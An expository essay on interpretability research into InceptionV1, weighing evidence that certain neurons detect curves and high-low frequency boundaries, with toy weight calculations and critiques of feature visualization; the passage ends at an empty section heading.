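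These demonstrations depend on tampering with the network, and nobody tampered with the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If the visualization for a class explains how the network recognises that class, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of the class in the layers leading up to the output. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the visualization were about as different from those for photographs of its class as the activations for photographs of two different classes are from each other. The similarity increased only in the last third.

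They also proved a general limit on predicting a unit's output from its highest and lowest outputs and the images that produce them. For any prediction rule based on this information, there is a possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that. The limit holds for neural networks in general, with a partial exception for units whose output is known to change only slowly as the image changes. For those units, one can at least tell whether the output for a new image will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

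Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other evidence. The 2020 curve study did combine it with other evidence, so the criticism applies more to a claim Cammarata and colleagues made at the end of that study, that a feature visualization and a few dataset examples, available online in seconds, are together strong evidence of what a neuron does. They also said they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance. That may be true, but it is not a good reason to trust first glances at other neurons.

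The test on unmodified networks used only units in the last layer, where the class each unit stands for is known. Its result may not apply to curve detectors, which have only four layers between them and the pixels, so an optimised image has fewer unusual ways to excite them. A test of this would compare how mixed3a responds to an optimised curve and to photographed curves.

Later work has mostly tried to repair feature visualization. The method in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and penalises changes to the network's intermediate activations. The resulting images passed the similarity test that ordinary feature visualizations had failed. On average, they resembled photographs of a class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. Some of this success is expected, because the penalty directly favours activations close to those of the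 starting photograph. The method can also mislead in a new way, since pushing a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus" adds bus-like details even though the iguana suppresses that unit. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer still found that current methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns, and proposed another replacement.

Much of the evidence about curve detectors does not depend on feature visualization. It includes photographs that Cammarata and colleagues labelled by hand or rotated, and curves that they drew. The hand-built neurons in *Curve Circuits* add to this evidence, and they are convincing because of how they respond to drawn curves. Drawing also tests causality better than optimisation does, because the experimenter decides what changes. If two drawings differ only in the curve, the curve must cause any difference in the response.

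### Generality

Photographs come without labels for the radius or orientation of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues wrote a program to draw curves with any combination of the two. They plotted each neuron's activation as a heatmap, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. These drawings were similar in orientation and curvature to the neuron's feature visualization, an image optimised to activate it, so two independent methods agree on what these neurons respond to.

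An activation 24 standard deviations above average is also far outside the normal range. Plain drawings are hardly more natural than optimised images, so they too may take an unusual route through the network. This concern is weaker for drawings because nobody found them by searching through thousands of pixel changes.

The active region of the heatmap is a triangle. For nearly straight curves, a neuron responds only within a narrow band of orientations, and the band widens as the curves get tighter. A tighter curve covers more orientations within the same patch, so it can be rotated further and still have a part that matches the neuron's preferred orientation. Across a 91-pixel patch, an arc with a radius of 200 pixels turns through only about 26 degrees, while one with a radius of 60 turns through about 99, and a full circle contains every orientation.

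A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. Curve detectors respond to it partially, in a narrow band of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues see this as a natural consequence of the detectors' tolerance for a wide range of radii.

Curve detectors fire for curves in many colours, but not equally strongly for all of them. The study found that filling in the shapes and changing their colours made little difference to the responses. However, the feature visualizations show strongly contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve, and Olah and colleagues report that the neurons respond more when the two sides differ in colour.

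To test whether these neurons respond to any shape with a contour at the right orientation, rather than to curves specifically, the group drew angles made of two straight lines and varied their orientation and sharpness. The heatmap of responses showed two streaks, each where one arm of the angle lined up with the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the streaks met, at the angle that most resembled the whole curve.

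Then they rounded the corner step by step until the angle became a curve. The peak response rose at every step, and the space between the two streaks filled in to form the triangle. A line at the right tangent therefore produces some response, two lines produce more, and a smooth arc produces the most. This is good evidence against the sceptic's suggestion, although angles are only one family of alternatives. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that they could not draw every possible shape.

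A more serious problem for generality is that wispy streaks run through the triangles in the heatmaps. Changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely perceive can shift the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and report the same problem even in the Gabor units of conv2d1, an early layer. They suspect there are worse cases among images that vary in more than two ways.

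Curve detectors therefore respond to many different curves, but not reliably to any particular one. Because their output changes suddenly, the exception that Geirhos and colleagues found for units whose output changes slowly probably doesn't apply to them.

Summary plots can hide this fragility. Cammarata and colleagues introduced the radial tuning curve, which shows a whole family of detectors at once by arranging orientations around a circle. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same kind of plot to curve features in vision transformers, newer networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. For each angle, the paper's plot shows the highest activation across all patches and all drawn curves with that angle, so a feature that fires for one curve in ten at some angle would look the same as a feature that fires for all ten.

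### Purity

Drawings of curves can't show what else makes a neuron fire, so the claim of purity depends on photographs. Cammarata himself labelled over 800 image patches without seeing how strongly each one had activated 3b:379. The group had divided the activation range into bands 100 units wide and drawn the same number of patches at random from each. He sorted the patches into four classes:

- Curve: a curve at about the neuron's orientation that crosses most of the patch.
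- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant flaw, such as being too flat or having an angle in it.
- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

The classes separated cleanly by activation, and strong activations came almost entirely from curves. However, many patches that made the neuron fire were in neither of the first two classes. Many of the group's attribution drawings for these patches showed subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether a faint curve was really there. The group suggested that 3b:379 detects curves better than a person does in these cases.

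That conclusion seems too generous. An attribution drawing shows whatever excites a particular mixture of mixed3a neurons, and many of the mixed3a neurons with the largest weights into 3b:379 are curve and line detectors, so the drawing would tend to contain curves even if the photograph did not. Having a second person label the same patches would have been a better check. It would also have shown how much the classes depend on the one labeller, who was the study's lead author.

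Strong activations are also very rare. The results, adjusted for how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, show that most patches labelled as curves cause weak activation or none.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the neuron's apparent misses at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they didn't report what share of all curves it detects. Suppose that 10 patches in 10,000 activate the neuron strongly and all of them contain curves, while 8,900 don't activate it at all. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of those 8,900 as curves, that produces 89 false curves, compared with 10 real ones. Some of the misses are probably genuine, though, because a tiny change in a drawing can easily reduce the neuron's response.

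"Curve Detectors" proposed judging the neuron by contribution to expected value, which is each activation level multiplied by how often it occurs. This estimates how much of the neuron's total output comes from each level. The table shows the arithmetic for an idealised neuron that fires on 11% of patches with exponentially distributed activations. The levels are multiples of the neuron's average activation when it fires.

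| Activation above | Share of all patches | Share of firing patches | Share of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.0% | 37% | 74% |
| 2× | 1.5% | 14% | 41% |
| 3× | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 4× | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |

Half a percent of patches supply a fifth of the output of neuron 3b:379. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its output. Cammarata and colleagues consider share of output a conservative measure, because strong activations may matter even more than it implies, for example where max pooling follows.

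The other 45% comes from patches in which a human labeller found no curves of the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues blame labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They may well be right, since some of the patches contain faint curves. The 55% shows that curves are the largest identifiable cause of the neuron's output and that no second cause stands out among the strong activations, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds only to curves. Olah and colleagues also say that the evidence doesn't fully exclude other stimuli that are rare or produce weaker activations.

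### Combing

The feature visualizations consistently show short lines sticking out of the curve at right angles on both sides, like the teeth of a comb. Perpendicular lines like these slightly increase the activation. The researchers call this combing, and it also occurs in line detectors and in curve detectors from other networks, including some trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet.

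Cammarata and colleagues list several possible explanations for combing without favouring any of them. Many curved objects in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help the network detect fur, or perpendicular lines might provide more contrast with the curve than a plain background does.

The last explanation treats combing as a side effect of how the network computes curves. To tell a single contour from a repeating texture, a curve detector has to respond less when parallel lines run alongside the curve. It could do this by receiving excitation from units that respond to perpendicular lines and are inhibited by parallel ones. Parallel lines would then remove that excitation, but their effect would be limited because the output of a ReLU unit never goes below zero. As a by-product, perpendicular lines would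 mildly excite the curve detector. On this account combing would serve no purpose of its own, which would also fit its appearance in line detectors.

Combing is too weak to count as a second function, but it added unwanted lines at right angles to the curves when the group used attribution to trace them in photographs. Combing also makes "responds to curves" an incomplete description, even of the images that excite these neurons most.

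### Family

Cammarata and colleagues tested the claim that the ten neurons are rotated versions of one detector. They took photographs that strongly activate one of the neurons, rotated the images, and recorded all ten responses. Plotted together, the responses form a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's response is roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response falls, the next one's rises.

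The researchers chose the photographs for their effect on one neuron, so rotating them away from their original position weakens that neuron's response, as expected. The other neurons then start to fire in order, which is informative because the selection does not guarantee it. The test also uses real photographs, so it is the evidence least open to concerns about unnatural images.

The bumps cover the full 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a line, looks different when turned upside down. The ten neurons are spaced unevenly rather than every 36 degrees, leaving some gaps that detectors for two orientations at once help to fill. Fel and colleagues have since argued that all ten read from a single continuous curve representation.

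InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, and Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. The mixed3b neurons have no echoes, so they are the clearest examples of curve detectors in the network. In mixed4a, it is harder to say which neurons count as curve detectors.

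When tested on drawn curves, channel 406 of mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. A circular rim seen this way forms an ellipse, and the tight turns at both ends of its broad arc might account for the extra responses. Cammarata and colleagues think it makes more sense to call the channel a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

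This is the reverse of the clock mistake with 3b:379. Judging by drawn curves alone, one would call 4a:406 a curve detector, but its responses to photographs count against that. Olah and colleagues don't count a unit as a curve detector if it uses curves to detect something else, such as circles, spirals or three-dimensional curvature. This rule is fairly easy to apply to most units, but for 4a:406 it requires deciding whether the rim of a cup is a curve or an object that contains one, which Cammarata and colleagues accept is a judgement call. Measurements could still help settle this. If a plain drawn ellipse activated the channel as strongly as a photographed cup, the shape would explain its response and there would be little reason to mention cups.

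## How curve detectors are built from edge and line detectors

Tests with drawn curves, labelled photographs and rotated images compare a curve detector's inputs with its outputs. Examining the weights is a separate check. If 3b:379 detects curves, its connections from mixed3a should implement a procedure for finding them. Someone who understands that procedure should be able to predict how the neuron responds to a new image, or rewrite the procedure from scratch.

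### Weights as small pictures

Colouring positive and negative weights differently turns the 5-by-5 grid of weights from a mixed3a channel to a curve detector into a small picture of where the earlier feature should appear. The input image is 224 pixels wide and this layer has 28 positions across, so neighbouring weights are 8 pixels apart in the image and the outermost ones are 32 pixels apart. Each mixed3a unit responds to a patch up to 59 pixels wide, so the whole grid covers up to 59 + 32 = 91 pixels.

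In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) gives an example from higher up in the network. A unit that responds to right-facing dog heads feeds a unit that responds to a dog's head and neck together. The grid of weights between them is positive on the right, where the head of a right-facing dog would be.

The simplest case for curves is the grid of weights from a mixed3a curve detector to a mixed3b curve detector with the same orientation. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. At every point along the larger curve, a smaller curve in a similar orientation adds to the sum. This works because a large curve changes direction slowly. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns only about 31 degrees between the outermost grid positions, so a small detector with the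 orientation of the arc's midpoint is at most about 15 degrees off anywhere on the grid.

If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on one side. For example, a small arch tilted clockwise matches the right half of a large upright arch better than the left half. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.

### A curve detector with three cells

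A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose there are three cells in a row, and each contains three line units, for lines at −45, 0 and +45 degrees. A +45 line rises to the right and a −45 line falls to the right. Each unit outputs 1 if its line is in the cell and 0 if not. The curve detector has these weights:

| Line unit | Left cell | Centre cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| +45° | +1 | 0 | −1 |
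| 0° | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| −45° | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Each row is the picture for one earlier channel. The +45 line should appear on the left, the horizontal line in the centre and the −45 line on the right, which together make an arch. The scores for five patterns, with a bias of zero, are:

| Pattern | Sum | After ReLU | Sum with the negative weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward arch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
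| Straight horizontal line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite curve (a cup) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +45° stripes in all three cells | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clutter that excites every line unit | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last column shows that without the negative weights, clutter scores as high as a perfect arch, so no bias can separate the two. When the negative weights are included, a bias of −1 reduces the output to zero for everything in the table except the arch, which still scores 2.

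Like the real curve detectors, the toy detector responds to straight lines. A horizontal line with three times the contrast of the arch also scores 3, because the sum grows in proportion to contrast. Adding weights of −½ for a horizontal line in the left and right cells would cancel the response to straight lines at any contrast. But a very gentle curve also looks horizontal in all three cells, so this change would also stop the detector from responding to gentle curves. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii and partially to straight edges, as we would expect without such a correction.

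Vision scientists have proposed similar units independently of work on classifiers. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* describes a model of human shape perception whose curve units, called arclets, each consist of three Gabor filters on a common circle. At each of six scales, the model has arclets for six turning angles in either direction and for straight contours. Each arclet therefore has a fixed curvature, whereas a single detector in mixed3b covers many curvatures.

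### From Gabors to clean curves

The toy starts from ready-made line units, but InceptionV1 has to compute those too. The main path looks like this:

| Layer | Units on the path to curves | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | Pixels |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabors and other early line-like units | Gabors at similar angles |
| conv2d2 | Lines and tiny curves | Line-like units placed along a line or an arc |
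| mixed3a | Longer lines, and curves with echoes | Lines and tiny curves |
| mixed3b | The ten curve detectors | Curves and lines |

The filters in conv2d1 are 1×1, so this layer can merge edges of either polarity but can't arrange them in space. Spatial arrangement starts in conv2d2, whose 3×3 filters cover positions 4 pixels apart. A line unit in conv2d2 has positive weights from complex Gabors that share one angle and lie along a line at that angle. A tiny curve unit has positive weights from Gabors whose angle changes from one position to the next, much as in the toy example. At each later stage, the positive weights likewise follow the tangent of the shape being detected.

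Colour also affects line detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes how they receive input from colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Horizontal colour boundaries of every hue excite a horizontal line detector, and vertical ones inhibit it. The line detector therefore responds more when the two sides of a line differ in colour, whatever the colours are. This probably partly explains why curve detectors respond more to curves that separate two colours.

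The OpenAI group divides the curve units of conv2d2 into two types. Concentric curve units respond best to several nested arcs of increasing radius, and the group believes they help later detectors tolerate a range of radii. Combed edge units respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out at right angles. Later curve detectors use these units as inputs, which is one way combing reaches mixed3b.

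### Where the echoes come from and how they disappear

The toy detector may explain why the curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a have echoes, which are weak responses to curves turned 180 degrees from the preferred orientation. With the negative weights removed, it scores 3 for an arch and 1 for a cup, the arch turned 180 degrees, because both shapes are horizontal in the middle. It scores 0 for a curve turned 90 degrees, like an opening bracket, because that curve is vertical in the centre cell and doesn't match the other two.

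One more layer can remove the arch unit's weak response to cups. The arch unit without negative weights scores 3 for an arch and 1 for a cup, and its upside-down version, the cup unit, scores the reverse. A later unit with a weight of 1 from the arch unit and −⅓ from the cup unit gives 3 − ⅓ = 2⅔ for an arch and 1 − 1 = 0 for a cup. Weak inhibition is enough because the cup unit fires strongly when the arch unit's response needs cancelling.

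In the learned weights between mixed3a and mixed3b, early curve detectors excite later ones of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation along the same tangent. This inhibition probably explains why the curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. The toy model can't be used to determine how strong the inhibition must be in the real network, where the strength of an echo varies with the unit and the curve.

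### Reading through the bottleneck

The bottleneck before mixed3b's 5×5 filters reduces the number of weights from 614,400 for a direct connection to 84,992. The 1×1 step has 256 × 32 weights and the 5×5 step has 32 × 25 × 96.

Because bottleneck channels are often polysemantic, researchers multiply the two steps together, which gives grids between labelled channels:

W(c → n; i, j) = Σ_b A(c → b) · B(b → n; i, j)

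Here c is a channel of mixed3a, n is a curve detector, b runs over the 32 bottleneck channels, and (i, j) is a grid position. A holds the 1×1 weights and B the 5×5 weights. If a channel for horizontal lines feeds two bottleneck channels, each of which feeds the curve detector, the formula adds the contributions of both routes. This is ordinary matrix multiplication, repeated for each of the 25 positions. *Visualizing Weights* obtains the same numbers by computing gradients through the network with each ReLU replaced by a linear function, which avoids having to find the individual weight arrays.

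Multiplying the weights of the two steps ignores the ReLU between them. Suppose one bottleneck channel computes max(0, L − P), where L is the activation of a line unit and P is that of a unit for perpendicular lines, and the curve detector has a weight of 2 from this channel. Multiplying the weights gives L a weight of 2 and P a weight of −2. If L = 1 and P = ½, the contribution is 1 whether it is calculated from these weights or from the full network. If L = 0 and P = 1, these weights give −2, but the actual contribution is 0 because the ReLU outputs 0. Through this channel, P can cancel L, but it can't reduce anything that reaches the curve detector by another route.

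Because the product ignores the ReLU, it can overstate inhibition. This seems to matter less for the curve circuit, where the grids show a regular arc of positive weights that rotates with the detector's orientation. There is no particular reason ignoring the ReLU would produce that pattern. Still, finding out how much a given negative weight matters requires looking at actual images.

### What the negative weights do

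*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that explaining features as combinations of simpler parts, such as a curve made of line segments, is "fundamentally incomplete" because it leaves out inhibition. About half of the weights in a typical network are negative.

The images that inhibit a neuron most don't fully explain its negative weights, because the ReLU turns every negative value into zero, however large. A negative weight changes the output only when something else in the patch would otherwise make the neuron fire. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, therefore looked for images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time, using 3b:379 as their case study.

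They multiplied each activation in the preceding layer by the gradient of 3b:379's pre-activation with respect to it, then added up the positive products (excitation) and negative products (inhibition) separately. The gradient is specific to each image, so it accounts for which bottleneck channels are inactive on that image. They plotted the two totals for every photograph in ImageNet's validation set. Patches of uniform colour produce almost no excitation or inhibition, curves in the preferred orientation produce mostly excitation, and curves in the opposite orientation produce mostly inhibition.

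Two further groups of patches have plenty of both excitation and inhibition. In one, the two come from different places, and the patches are easy to interpret because a curve in the right place and orientation appears alongside a conflicting curve elsewhere. In the other, they come from the same place through different channels, as with the clutter in the toy example. Hamblin and colleagues found these patches harder to interpret, since a heatmap highlights the same spot for both firing and not firing. To separate the two influences, they generated one image from the positive products and another from the negative ones, whereas the earlier curve study had combined both in a single drawing.

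They also raise a problem with their own method. If mixed3a stores features in superposition, a feature unrelated to curves can partly activate a channel that the curve detector uses. The network must then use a negative weight elsewhere to cancel this interference. An image containing this feature but nothing relevant to curves would show large excitation and large inhibition. Some of the negative weights in the curve circuit could be such corrections, and the weight grids alone would not reveal this.

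### Rotating the weights

Rotating the three-cell arch detector a quarter turn anticlockwise gives another member of its family. The cells now form a column, with the old left cell at the bottom. The line units rotate too, so +45 becomes 135, which is the same line as −45, and the horizontal line becomes vertical. The new detector has weights of +1 for (bottom, −45), (centre, 90) and (top, +45), and −1 for (bottom, +45) and (top, −45). It responds to a curve shaped like an opening bracket. The line units have to rotate with the positions because the old units, stacked in a column, would not form a continuous contour.

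Rotating the arch detector by a half turn gives the cup detector, which has weights of +1 for (left, −45), (centre, 0) and (right, +45), and −1 for (left, +45) and (right, −45). Each detector scores −1 on the other's shape.

A function f is equivariant if f(g · x) = g · f(x) for every transformation g in some set. Here x is an image patch, f gives the outputs of a family of detectors for different orientations, and g is a rotation. On the left side of the equation g rotates the patch, and on the right it moves each output to the detector for the rotated orientation. With ten detectors evenly spaced in orientation, rotating the patch by 36 degrees would move each detector's output to its neighbour.

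The corresponding rule for the weights is W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where T replaces a unit with its rotated counterpart, including its rotated position. The weight between two units then depends only on their relative position and orientation. Eight early orientations and eight late ones give 64 grids of weights, but only eight need to be understood, because the rest are rotated copies.

Olah and colleagues show this rotational symmetry in InceptionV1 with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. The early detector with the same orientation excites each one, and the early detector with the opposite orientation inhibits it. The arcs of positive and negative weights rotate along with the detectors. They say they chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example is a best case. A square grid also maps exactly onto itself only when it is rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.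 Rotating a 5×5 grid by 36 degrees requires approximation, and the ten learned detectors are unevenly spaced as well. The symmetry in the weights can therefore only be approximate, and Olah and colleagues warn that one unit in a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception that the family description misses.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, but its version of mixed3b contained curve detectors, boundary detectors and several other families known from InceptionV1. They count this as a successful prediction. The curve detectors support the claim that curve families are natural for such networks to learn, because the design forced the network to have rotated copies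 but did not force any of the copied patterns to be a curve.

Equivariance also helps to check how later layers use curve detectors. If these units detect curves, a circle unit should be excited by arches above its centre, cups below it, and inward-opening brackets at its sides. Olah and colleagues found this pattern at three successive scales, with small curves forming small circles in mixed3a and larger curves forming larger circles in mixed4a. They also found "evolute" units, which respond to curves that face away from the centre. The weights into and out of the curve detectors are therefore both consistent with the units detecting curves, which would probably not be the case if the label were wrong.

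### Writing the circuit by hand

*Curve Circuits* provides the most demanding test of this account, an artificial version of the circuit whose weights Olah set by hand without copying values from InceptionV1. Cammarata later extended the network, which has around 50,000 parameters. Gabor detectors feed early line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and small curves, which in turn feed the final curve detectors. Setting the weights by hand is feasible because they follow a rule. At each step, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape being detected, and rotating one set of weights produces the rest of the family.

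The artificial neurons' activations approximately matched those of the natural neurons on the same drawn curves, across a range of radii and orientations. However, the artificial neurons lacked InceptionV1's tolerance of colours and textures.

This difference matters because much of the difficulty of finding curves in photographs comes from colour and texture. A few dozen lines of code can find an arc on a plain background, but InceptionV1 also has to find the rim of a cup against a patterned tablecloth. *Curve Circuits* credits Cammarata with tracing how the network's shape units take in increasingly sophisticated texture and colour units from layer to layer. The hand-written version reproduces the algorithm's geometry much better than its handling of colour and texture.

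A match on drawn curves doesn't on its own prove that InceptionV1 computes curves the same way as the hand-written algorithm. Two quite different sets of weights can give nearly the same outputs on one kind of image, and the algorithm was designed for these images. The case is stronger because the account originally came from reading the learned weights. The grids contain the tangent pattern, and the rebuilt network shows that this pattern is enough to produce curve-selective responses. If the pattern had been a coincidence, or had depended on something in the weights that the group overlooked, the reconstruction might well have failed.

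In his 2023 talk, Olah treats the rewriting as the strongest evidence on curve detectors. He says superposition is the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere, because it makes the visible network like a folded-up copy of a larger, sparser one, and one can't be sure what a weight does without first unfolding the network.

### The weights nobody read

Each curve detector has 6,400 multiplied-out weights from mixed3a, and the tangent pattern describes only the large ones. Olah and colleagues found nothing in the many small weights to suggest that something else also makes the detector fire.

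A tail of small weights can have little effect on most images but a large effect on a few, depending on whether the contributions cancel. Suppose that 100 of the 6,400 weights have a size of 1, the other 6,300 have a size of 0.05, and all inputs are equally active. If the small weights have random signs, their contributions typically add up to about 4, which is negligible next to the 100 that the large weights can contribute. But if an image activates only the inputs whose small weights are positive, and there are 3,150 of these, their contributions add up to about 158, which is more than the large weights can contribute.

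The tail of small weights might also explain some of 3b:379's responses to patches where the labeller saw no suitable curve, since small weights are most likely to make a difference when an activation is weak. One could test this by setting the small weights to zero and checking whether the weak responses disappear while the strong ones remain. Olah and colleagues say that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

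### Extracting circuits automatically

Setting weights to zero can also be used to find circuits automatically. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a method that Hamblin and colleagues developed in 2022. The method scores each kernel, the grid of weights from one channel to another, by its influence on a chosen neuron, then prunes the kernels with the lowest scores. The smaller network that remains should still reproduce the neuron's responses.

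Applying this to a curve detector would directly measure the tail, meaning how many kernels one can remove before the responses to curves change. Someone would still have to interpret the pruned network, because keeping 5% of the kernels may preserve a neuron's output without making it any clearer why the neuron produces it. The result also depends on the images used to compute the scores, so a kernel that matters only for rare textures could score close to zero.

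Other work on vision networks, including *Automatic discovery of visual circuits* (Rajaram et al., 2024) and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), starts from visual concepts instead of single neurons. Curve detectors would be a useful test for such methods because people have worked out their main connections by hand, which they haven't done for most concepts. An automatic method that missed the excitation from matching curves or the inhibition from opposite ones would clearly be wrong.

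Language model research has taken a different route towards automation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traces this route from activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a model's internal activations with those from another input to see which ones change the output, to automated searches over the whole network. These searches scale poorly, so later methods estimate the effect of each replacement from gradients. Like the closely related products that Hamblin and colleagues computed for 3b:379, these estimates are accurate for small changes but less reliable for large ones, and replacing an activation can be a large change.

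Another way to deal with the tail is to train networks that don't have one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After pruning, the circuits for simple tasks often contained neurons for recognisable concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. *Visualizing Weights* had raised the same possibility for sparse networks in 2021, but called it speculative whether the conclusions would carry over to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results on coupling a sparse model's layers to those of an existing dense model, so that the sparse model can stand in for the dense one. Researchers could in principle do this with InceptionV1's early layers and check whether the tangent pattern is still there.

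All these methods, like the curve circuit, rest on the assumption that channels or neurons are the right parts to connect. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) drops this assumption and searches for directions in the space of all the weights, each of which changes many weights together. Another option is to keep the weight grids but use them to connect directions instead of single channels. If u is a direction in mixed3a and v a direction in mixed3b, the weight from u to v at each grid position is the sum of v_n · W(c → n) · u_c over all pairs of channels c and n. This reduces to an ordinary weight when u and v each pick out a single channel. When u and v are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, as in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, the result is a grid between two learned features. One can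 then check whether these grids rotate more regularly than the grids between channels do.

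## Texture and frequency detectors

Researchers expected to find curve detectors in vision networks, since biologists had already found such cells in animals and it is easy to guess how a network could build a curve from edges. This left open the possibility that reading neurons and weights works only for features people already have in mind. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) addressed this concern in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which describes a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that the OpenAI group had not expected. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth or blurry texture on the other.

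Olah and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors while studying the early layers neuron by neuron, and say the neurons confused them at first. This one family shows that unexpected features can be understandable, but not that most are, since the group wrote in detail only about neurons it had managed to explain.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the rate at which light and dark alternate across an image. Stripes that repeat every 6 pixels have a higher frequency than stripes that repeat every 60. Hair, feathers and woven cloth contain a lot of high frequencies, while a clear sky contains almost none. Blur removes high frequencies first. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 6-pixel window erases the 6-pixel stripes but leaves the 60-pixel stripes with about 98% of their contrast.

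If a photographer focuses on a bird in front of a distant hedge, the frequency changes at the bird's outline, even where the bird and the hedge have the same colour and brightness. A simple edge filter misses this change. Consider a row of twelve pixels, with fine stripes on the left and plain grey on the right:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½

Suppose the left half of a row of 12 pixels alternates between 1 and 0, and every pixel in the right half is 0.5. A filter with weights of 1 for the left half and −1 for the right half gives 3 − 3 = 0, because both halves have the same average brightness. If an earlier layer has one unit that computes the difference between neighbouring pixels and another that computes its negative, their sum after the ReLU is the absolute difference. This is 1 for each of the five neighbouring pairs on the left and 0 for each pair on the right, so a later unit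 that adds the left half and subtracts the right half gets 5. Without the ReLU, the differences on the left would add up to only 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

Vision scientists call a boundary like this, which isn't defined by a change in brightness, a second-order boundary. A network needs a ReLU between two sets of weights to detect one reliably, so these detectors can't appear in the first layer.

### Testing the fifteen neurons

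Schubert and colleagues used much the same methods as the curve study. They optimised several images at once for neuron 3a:136 and rewarded differences between them, and every image kept the contrast between fine and coarse texture. The photographs that most excited the neuron included the lattice of a microphone and the head feathers of a hummingbird, each against a blurred background, as well as a watermark's text and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. High-low frequency detectors often fire at the edge of an object, but they can also fire at a change of texture within one.

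The group then drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the images' orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees.

Drawn images can reveal a detector only if they contain the pattern it detects. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, reported the same kind of unit in AlexNet a few months before the OpenAI group first described its own. Following a study of cells in the monkey visual cortex that prefer slightly blurred shapes, they showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. Seven units in the second layer met their strict criterion for preferring blur, and only one of these responded to a boundary between sharp and blurred regions. But when they looked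 at the photographs that most excited and most suppressed each of the layer's 256 units, they judged that 36 were mainly units of this kind. The drawn shapes had missed most of them because blurring a whole shape raises such a unit's response on one side of the boundary and lowers it on the other.

Entezari and Bair acknowledge that their count is subjective. However, two groups using different networks arrived at nearly the same description, which makes it less likely that it reflects one team's expectations.

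The evidence is thinner than it is for 3b:379. Schubert and colleagues show only the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, so they cannot estimate how much of its output comes from other patterns. They also rely on the argument that an optimised image reveals what causes a neuron to activate, and later experiments have weakened that argument. The label also omits a possible sensitivity to colour. The optimised images show only greens and magentas on the detailed side, and Schubert and colleagues suspect that the units detecting fine texture are slightly sensitive to those colours.

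An experiment by Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, suggests that "high-low frequency" describes something more specific than "boundary", and that InceptionV1 isn't the only network that represents the distinction. They collected the photographs that most excited InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and those that most excited its boundary and curve detectors. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sets apart using the activations of a different network, ResNet-18. The probe was right about 75 to 90% of the time, depending on the layer, against 50% for guessing. However, the test set had only 20 images, so each one counted for five percentage points.

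### Two groups of inputs

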